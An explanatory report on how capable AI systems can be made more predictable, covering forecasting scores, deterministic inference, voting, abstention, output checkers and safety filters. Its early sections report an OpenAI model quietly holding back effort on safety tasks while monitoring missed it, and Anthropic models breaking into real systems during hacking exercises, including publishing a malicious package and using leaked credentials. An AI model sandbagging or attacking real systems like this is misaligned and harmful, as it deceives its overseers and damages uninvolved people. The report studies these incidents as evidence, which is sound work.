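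The model's responses didn't mention that it was holding back, and OpenAI's monitoring mostly missed the behavior. The drop was associated with ethical doubts about the work, some of which involved teaching models to evade monitors. OpenAI concluded that an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks. It found that the gap grew during reinforcement learning but could not identify the exact cause.

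This would barely have affected Q. A forecaster who applied the 16% rate to the safety tasks would have had an average Brier score of 0.0936, compared with 0.09 for one who knew the true rate. The score depends on how often outcomes differ from forecasts, not why, though a quiet drop in effort on safety work matters far more than the same drop caused by harder questions. The difference was easy to forecast once the company knew to look at the stated purpose.

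Sol and Astra differ in much besides capability, so comparing just these two models can't show whether greater capability made behavior less predictable. The growth during Astra's own training is better evidence because it follows one model over time, but that training changed the model's values and habits as well as its skills.

### Attacks on real systems during tests

In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real systems. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they have to find hidden data by breaking into practice machines. They had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. The incidents involved four models and seven runs, each lasting between about 10 and 34 hours.

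Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It found a disposable email service, registered an account on PyPI (the repository from which most Python software is installed), and published three versions of a malicious package. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and one leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise.

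An internal research model broke into other people's accounts and stopped as soon as it realized the accounts were real. Anthropic reran the model from earlier points in that run, and in most of the reruns the model continued the attack. Someone who read only the original run would have concluded that the model would reliably stop.

The company also changed its explanation. In July it attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures, because the models kept stating that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that their reasoning was biased toward that belief and that they were reckless in pursuing the task. Stronger evidence that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm, but its actions did not change meaningfully until the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7, by contrast, attacked much less often when researchers added signs that nobody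 had authorized the attack.

Anthropic had seen milder forms of both faults in earlier tests, but its pre-release checks did not reveal their severity. Those checks had never included an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real and could not be solved within the permitted systems. Anthropic has added such a test and thinks other gaps probably remain.

#### Newer models in the same situation

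When Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Biased reasoning had also generally declined from one released model to the next. If greater capability caused this behavior, we would expect newer models to behave worse. However, a model that recognizes a simulation may act differently in reality.

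The safer models are harder to predict in this test. If a run counts as valid when it avoids severe harm, and the forecaster knows only the overall rate, then V is 0.2 for Mythos 5 and 0.7 for the newer models. Q rises from 0.16 to 0.21 because the success rate has moved closer to the middle of the range, as it did with early models' addition. Few people would prefer Mythos 5 for being easier to forecast, since it does severe harm in 80% of runs.

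#### How often it happens

Incident reports are a poor guide to how often incidents happen, because the rate depends on which runs are counted. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests in which a model might have reached the internet, and found six of the seven known incidents, or one in 23,500. A later search of 481 million records, most of them from other kinds of work, found nothing else as serious. Seven incidents in that larger set is about one in 69 million.

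The UK AI Security Institute got a very different figure in its own tests of Mythos 5, for which it deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%, and it applies to one model on one type of exercise without the usual safeguards. None of these figures gives the chance of harm in ordinary use.

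Differences in access make generations of models even harder to compare. Nobody let a 2023 model run unattended for 34 hours with hacking tools, because it would have achieved nothing. If one had tried to publish a malicious package, it would probably have been unable to get the email address it needed. Two models could be equally reckless, but only the more capable one would appear in an incident report. To find out whether newer models are less predictable, researchers would have to put old and new models in the same situations with the same tools, and count failed attacks as well as successful ones.

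## Design choices that make systems more predictable, and their costs

Developers can make AI systems more predictable in several ways, most of which don't require making the system less accurate. These methods usually require more computation, slow the system's responses or narrow the range of tasks it can do. Better methods can reduce these drawbacks. In 2025, the first published method for making a language model repeat its answers exactly slowed it by about 60%. By November 2026, a newer method had cut the slowdown to between 4% and 17% in its developers' own tests.

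### Averaging several answers

If a model's errors vary from run to run, combining several answers cancels some of the variation. Hägele and colleagues tested this by having o4-mini answer every GPQA question 320 times, each time giving a probability for every option. They averaged the probabilities over groups of up to 32 answers, then compared ten groups of the same size to measure how much the averages still varied.

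Doubling the size of the group halved the variance but left the bias unchanged. For example, if a single answer has a squared bias of 0.06 and a variance of 0.12, a group of two would have a variance of 0.06 and the same squared bias.

| Answers averaged | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.120 | 0.180 | 67% |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.030 | 0.090 | 33% |
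| 32 | 0.06 | 0.004 | 0.064 | 6% |

Most of the benefit of averaging comes from the first few answers. The error that remains is the same in every answer, so averaging can't remove it. Averaging 32 answers also takes 32 times as much computation as generating one, although a server can generate them all at once.

Many systems take a majority vote instead of averaging probabilities. If a question has two possible answers and each attempt has an independent 70% chance of being right, a vote of five attempts is right 84% of the time, and Q falls from 0.21 to 0.14. On a two-option question that the model usually gets wrong, voting lowers accuracy, as does always choosing an agent's most common result. With more options, voting can help even when the model is right less than half the time. If it picks the right answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time, a large enough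 vote will almost always be right.

A vote can also hide disagreement that would warn users an answer is less reliable. An answer that won by 17 votes to 15 deserves less trust than one that won by 32 to 0. Similarly, agents that took many different routes to an answer were more often wrong. Reporting the vote split along with the answer preserves this information.

Averaging over repeated runs does not work when actions are irreversible. An agent that deletes records from a database cannot delete them 32 times and average the results. It could instead sample several choices for each action and take the most common one, or try the whole task in several copies of the database, if the database can be copied. Averaging the actions themselves may be dangerous. If half of a self-driving car's candidate plans pass a tree on the left and half pass it on the right, the average plan hits the tree.

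Developers can also give a model a larger reasoning budget, which lets it write more before answering. In the same study, larger budgets improved accuracy on GPQA and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. The reduction was much smaller than the difference in error-incoherence between a model's shorter and longer runs on the same question. Hägele and colleagues suspect that extra reasoning gives a model more chances to find and correct mistakes, but the companies have not published how their budgets work.

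### Making answers repeat exactly

A language model often produces different text from the same prompt even at temperature zero, where it always picks the most probable next token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains why.

Computers round numbers after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because rounding drops the 0.1, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. When the lab added the same eight numbers in random orders, it got 102 different totals.

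The variation comes from other users' requests. A server processes requests that arrive together as a batch, and the order of its additions depends on the size of the batch, so the rounding changes when the server gets busier. A common explanation had been that the parallel parts of a graphics chip (GPU) finish in a random order, but the lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical results.

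This usually has no visible effect because one token is clearly more probable than the rest. Occasionally two tokens are almost equally probable, and the rounding determines which one is chosen. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) sent 350 requests to Llama 3.1 8B, first one at a time and then under a realistic load. The two responses to a request often matched for hundreds of tokens but had almost nothing in common after the first difference. *The Unseen Variable*, a summary of the lab's work, reports that one prompt produced 80 different texts in 1,000 runs at temperature zero.

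The effect on correctness is much smaller. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-30B-A3B the same 1,319 school mathematics problems under three loads. The wording of the model's response changed on 790 problems, and the final answer changed on 33. Accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%, so about as many answers became right as became wrong.

#### What exact repetition costs

Thinking Machines Lab made LLM inference deterministic by always adding numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. This is slower because a server with few requests can no longer split one long sum among its idle processors. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a test took 26 seconds in normal mode, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

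SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, adopted the method and reduced the average slowdown to about 34%, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). Its developers still recommended the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducing results. One reason is that a single user who needs exactly repeatable output can slow down everyone else. In a test by Gond and colleagues, a server handling 11 requests together produced 931 tokens a second, but only 415 when one of the 11 required a deterministic answer.

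*LLM-42* describes a server that limits the slowdown to requests that need reproducible output. The server generates text at full speed, then recomputes short stretches of it, adding numbers in a fixed order. If a token differs, the server returns to the last matching token and continues from there. More than half of the requests never needed this correction.

*Detent* describes a faster way to make every request repeatable. Many of the fast routines for adding numbers already give the same result in any batch, and results vary because the server switches between routines. Xin and colleagues identified the few values that control this choice and fixed them in advance. Their servers took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as normal, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes built into SGLang and a similar program, vLLM. Accuracy on the mathematics problems was about the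 same in all modes.

These designs also reduce flexibility. Xin and colleagues tune the fixed values to the expected traffic. In their worst case, values tuned for the wrong kind of traffic made responses take about four times as long. Answers repeat only when the model, hardware setup and settings stay the same. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or type of GPUs changes answers, especially in reasoning models, where an early rounding difference can alter everything that follows. *Vosti* (2026) goes beyond testing and proves that each request gets the same answer, provided its assumptions about the software hold.

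Making a model's computations exactly repeatable can even improve its capability. During reinforcement learning, one program usually generates the model's answers and another calculates how to adjust the model, and the two round numbers differently. Xin and colleagues used a training recipe known to collapse because of this mismatch. With normal software, a small model's score on a mathematics competition fell from 29.2% to 8.5%. When the rounding matched, training stayed stable but took 18% longer per token. They tested only one small model, with a recipe chosen for its instability, so most training runs would probably gain less.

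#### Repeatable but not foreseeable

An answer can be the same on every run and still be impossible to predict. Suppose a model correctly answers 70% of questions of some kind, and nothing visible in a question shows whether it will succeed. Deterministic inference fixes the result for each question, but V for new questions is still 0.70, and Q is still 0.21 for a forecaster who has not seen the answers. Only someone who has already run the same prompt on the same setup knows the result, and changing even a comma in the prompt may change it.

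SGLang can also reproduce answers at higher temperatures by calculating each "random" choice from a number called a seed. The same prompt and seed always give the same text, but nobody can tell from the seed what the text will be.

Repeatability is most useful after something has gone wrong, because engineers can replay the run and look for the cause. They learn little from an exact replay about how often the problem occurs. When Anthropic reran a research model that had stopped attacking real accounts, most of the reruns continued the attack. Exact replays would all have stopped, so Anthropic could find the danger only because the reruns varied.

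### Declining tasks that will probably fail

A system that fails often can still be useful if it attempts only the tasks it is likely to complete. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* defines a system's validity envelope as the largest set of conditions in which its success rate is at least ω and the predictor's error is at most σ, where the user chooses both numbers. For a self-driving car that struggles in fog, the envelope might be all journeys in clear weather.

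In the paper's 2022 GPT-3 experiment, the user declined every data-formatting task for which the assessor predicted less than a 1% chance of success. This avoided 46% of the failures and lost 1.5% of the correct answers.

| | Attempt everything | Decline the least promising |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks attempted | 1,000 | 786 |
| Correct answers | 552 | 544 |
| Wrong answers | 448 | 242 |
| Accuracy on attempted tasks | 55.2% | 69.2% |

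Declining about a fifth of the tasks removed nearly half of the errors but also lost eight correct answers. These were about 4% of the declined tasks, so the assessor was somewhat overconfident, but it was accurate enough to be useful. It also saved computation, because GPT-3 did not run on the declined tasks. GPT-3's own confidence predicted success slightly better, but using it meant running the model first.

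As the user becomes more cautious, more tasks are declined and the system completes fewer. Suppose a predictor can sort 100 tasks into 50 that a system completes 98% of the time, 30 that it completes 80% and 20 that it completes 30%. In the next table, a declined task counts as a failure known in advance.

| Tasks attempted | Accuracy on attempted tasks | V over all 100 tasks | Q over all 100 tasks |
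|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 79% | 0.79 | 0.100 |
| Best 80 | 91% | 0.73 | 0.058 |
| Best 50 | 98% | 0.49 | 0.010 |

The table traces a sloping frontier, with each step down lowering both V and Q. The best place to stop depends on how much harm errors do. Attempting 80 tasks is best if an error does as much harm as a correct answer does good, and attempting 50 is best if an error does five times that much harm.

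Abstaining works only if the predictor can distinguish tasks the agent will complete correctly from tasks it will fail. Many current agents' stated confidence is not a good enough guide to this, as the Princeton tests showed, so a separate predictor trained on past results may be necessary. Such predictors are less accurate on unfamiliar kinds of task, where users most need a warning.

Developers could also make it easier for people to guess which tasks a model will handle correctly. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes a proposal to penalize errors on easy questions more heavily during training than errors on hard ones. A user could then rely on the model for easy work and check the rest. The model might do worse on hard questions, depending on how strongly developers applied the penalty.

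### Checking outputs instead of predicting them

A user who can check a result before relying on it has less need to predict it. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* treats the checker as a predictor that sees the output as well as the task. The best predictor that sees both can't do worse than the best one that sees only the task, so checking can reduce Q without any change to the system.

In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 math problems (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*). The model had tried about 4,000 problems (Mowshowitz, 2026, *New Math from OpenAI*), so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. Knowing that rate in advance would not have let anyone predict which problems it would solve.

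*...and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, 2026) reports that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check. Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. A mathematician who trusts Lean doesn't need to know how reliable the model is, but still has to confirm that the formal statement, which is usually much shorter than the proof, matches the intended problem.

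OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error. A proof checker catches a wrong sign in an argument if the statement and definitions are right. Without one, a reader has to find such errors by hand or rely on the model's general record.

Most work has no checker as good as Lean. Tests cover only some of a program's behavior, and a reviewer may miss a subtle flaw. How well an imperfect checker works also depends on the system it checks. Suppose a checker accepts 95% of correct answers and 1% of wrong ones.

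| Share of answers that are correct before checking | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 1% | 51% |

The same checker is excellent for a model that is right half the time and nearly useless for one that is right 1% of the time. This matters when an agent keeps trying until something passes, because if it has no correct solution, each attempt is another chance for a wrong one to pass.

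Checking also takes time and may take as much effort as the original work. For an agent that acts on the world, checking helps only if it happens before the action.

#### Safety filters

Control engineers can check a machine's actions while it is running by putting a safety filter between a complicated controller and the motors. The filter replaces any command that would put the machine in a state from which it could not recover.

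Suppose a delivery robot travels at 2 meters per second and can brake at 2 meters per second squared, so it needs 1 meter to stop. Ten times a second, the filter works out where the planner's next command would leave the robot. It passes the command on if the robot would still have room to stop, and otherwise applies the brakes.

1. The robot is 1.1 meters from a wall, and the planner's command would keep it moving at full speed.
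2. A tenth of a second later, it would be 0.9 meters from the wall and would need 1 meter to stop.
3. The filter rejects the command and brakes at once. The robot stops 0.1 meters from the wall.

If the robot has room to stop at one check, it will still have room at the next, whichever command it follows. It can therefore never hit a stationary wall, whatever the planner does.

Lui Sha described a related design in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A high-performance controller normally runs the machine, and a simpler, verified controller takes over if the machine is about to leave the region where the simpler one can keep it safe. In *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), Aaron Ames and colleagues survey a method that instead changes each unsafe command as little as possible.

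The guarantee depends on assumptions about the machine and its surroundings. On a wet floor that halves the braking force, the robot in the example would hit the wall at about 1.3 meters per second. A cautious designer could assume the weaker braking all the time, but the robot would be slower even on dry floors. Where it can see only 1 meter ahead, its top speed would fall from 2 meters per second to about 1.4. If people might step out from anywhere, the filter may hardly let it move.

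A filter makes one kind of outcome predictable but can make another worse. For example, observers can predict that a delivery robot with a collision filter won't hit a wall, but the robot may deliver fewer parcels, and they still can't tell which route it will take.

The same idea works for software agents when the limit can be stated exactly. If a program blocks any refund above $200 and allows no more than 50 refunds a day, an airline cannot lose more than $10,000 a day through its agent's refunds, whatever the language model outputs. But a simple filter cannot check whether each refund was fair.

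### Fixed rules and judgment

Developers also have to decide how much a model should follow fixed rules rather than use its own judgment. Suppose a refund agent approves every request made within 30 days and refuses the rest. It is right 95% of the time (V = 0.95), and anyone who knows the customer's circumstances can identify the cases it gets wrong, such as a flood that delayed the request until day 31 (Q = 0). Another agent weighs each case and is right 97% of the time (V = 0.97), but its mistakes show no pattern (Q = 0.029).

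The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 argues that rules make behavior more predictable, violations easier to identify, and models harder to manipulate. But rules can't anticipate every situation, and following them rigidly can defeat their purpose. Judgment adapts better to new situations but is harder to predict and evaluate. Anthropic relies mainly on judgment and reserves absolute rules for cases where an error could be catastrophic, such as requests for help with mass-casualty weapons.

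The constitution also warns that training a model on a narrow rule could affect its behavior in situations the rule doesn't cover. For example, a model trained to recommend professional help whenever someone discusses their feelings, even when this doesn't help the person, might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about the people it talks to. If that happens, the rule would make the model's responses to people discussing their feelings easier to predict, but its behavior in other situations harder to predict.

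OpenAI's Model Spec, the corresponding document for its models, ranks instructions by authority, with OpenAI's own rules first, then a developer's instructions, then a user's. Many default behaviors apply only until a developer or user changes them. Someone who knows the instructions can often work out which will take priority without running the model. But under the Model Spec, models are also meant to follow the spirit of instructions as well as the letter, which takes judgment.

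Experiments give only indirect evidence about the choice. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu et al., 2023) trained models with feedback based on specific principles or one general principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". The largest models learned to avoid many kinds of harmful behavior from the general principle alone, but detailed principles still gave better control over particular harms. The study measured how harmful the responses were, not how predictable they were.

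A written rule makes behavior predictable only if its readers agree on what it means and the model follows it. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) reports more than 70,000 situations, generated to make two legitimate principles conflict, in which twelve leading models behaved very differently. Some of these differences are unsurprising, because the models came from four companies with different aims. But OpenAI's models were also much more likely to violate their own specification in these situations, and the models that judged compliance often disagreed about what the specification required.

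### Combining fast and slow parts

Some tradeoffs between speed and accuracy become less severe when a system combines fast, less accurate parts with slower, more accurate ones. *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures* (Nakahira, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studies this in people, using the example of a mountain biker following a winding trail while bumps jolt the bike. For the same amount of tissue, a nerve can have a few thick fibers, which carry rough signals quickly, or many thin ones, which carry detailed signals slowly.

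A simplified calculation shows why it helps to have both. Suppose a disturbance pushes the bike by up to one unit in each time step. If corrections take T steps to work and the nerve carries R bits per step, the smallest possible worst-case error is

T + 1/(2^R − 1).

The first term is the error caused by disturbances that arrive before a correction can take effect. The second is the error that remains because the signal is rough. A rider can see a bend in the trail well before reaching it, so for bends the delay doesn't matter and only the second term applies.

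Suppose also that a nerve with a delay of T steps carries T bits per step. Reflexes handle the bumps, leaving the bends to planning.

| Reflex delay | Planning delay | Error from bumps | Error from bends | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.33 | 0.33 | 2.67 |
| 8 | 8 | 8.00 | 0.00 | 8.01 |
| 1 | 8 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |

If both nerves have to be the same, the lowest total worst-case error is 2.67. Combining a fast reflex with slow, precise planning reduces it to 2.00. The lower error improves capability and also makes the rider's position easier to predict, because the bike stays within a narrower range.

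Adding layers does not remove the limits of feedback, because the reflex can still correct a bump only after it hits. The error from bumps therefore never falls below 2. Planning helps because the rider can see the trail ahead, much as a weather forecast would help an agent that orders stock.

Nakahira and colleagues also had people steer along a winding path in a video game, with and without bumps. The results were consistent with separate fast and slow loops, but only four people took part.

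*Internal Feedback in Biological Control* (2021) points out that varied parts make good performance possible, but that a system also needs a suitable architecture to achieve it. In the biking example, if the planner detected a bump eight steps late and corrected for it again, it would undo the reflex's work. The designer has to give each layer its own job or give each layer information about what the other has done. The extra parts also take up space and use energy.

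A robot can similarly divide its work between a slow language-model planner and a fast safety filter. The planner can take several seconds to choose a route because the filter checks for danger ten times a second and starts braking while the robot still has room to stop.

### Which choices shift the frontier

A design choice moves a system along the capability–predictability frontier if it improves either V or Q but worsens the other. It shifts the frontier if it makes possible a combination of V and Q that no earlier design could reach.

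| Choice | Effect on capability and predictability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Declining more tasks, with the same predictor | Fewer correct answers and fewer unexpected failures | Moves along the frontier |
| A more cautious safety filter | Fewer completed tasks and a firmer limit on harm | Moves along the frontier |
| More fixed rules | Probably more mistakes in unusual cases and clearer behavior in ordinary ones | Probably moves along the frontier, but the experiments above did not measure Q |
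| Averaging or voting | Less variation, and usually better accuracy | Shifts the frontier, for more computation |
| Reliable checks on outputs | The same correct answers, with the wrong ones identified | Shifts the frontier where such a check exists |
| Fast and slow parts together | A smaller worst-case error | Shifts the frontier, for more hardware |
| Deterministic inference | Exact repetition, with little change in V or Q on new questions | Does neither |

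Training on varied images made classifiers more stable at every frequency with almost no loss of accuracy, so it is one of the choices that shift the frontier between capability and predictability.

Whether a design choice involves a tradeoff depends on what the designer holds fixed. Voting among 32 answers from a small model can involve one when computing power is limited, because the same computation might instead produce a more accurate answer from a much larger model. When a system abstains using a given predictor of failure, declining more tasks always gives up some correct answers, but a better predictor gives up fewer of them for the same reduction in errors. With a perfect predictor, the system would decline only the tasks it was going to fail, so abstaining would not reduce its capability.
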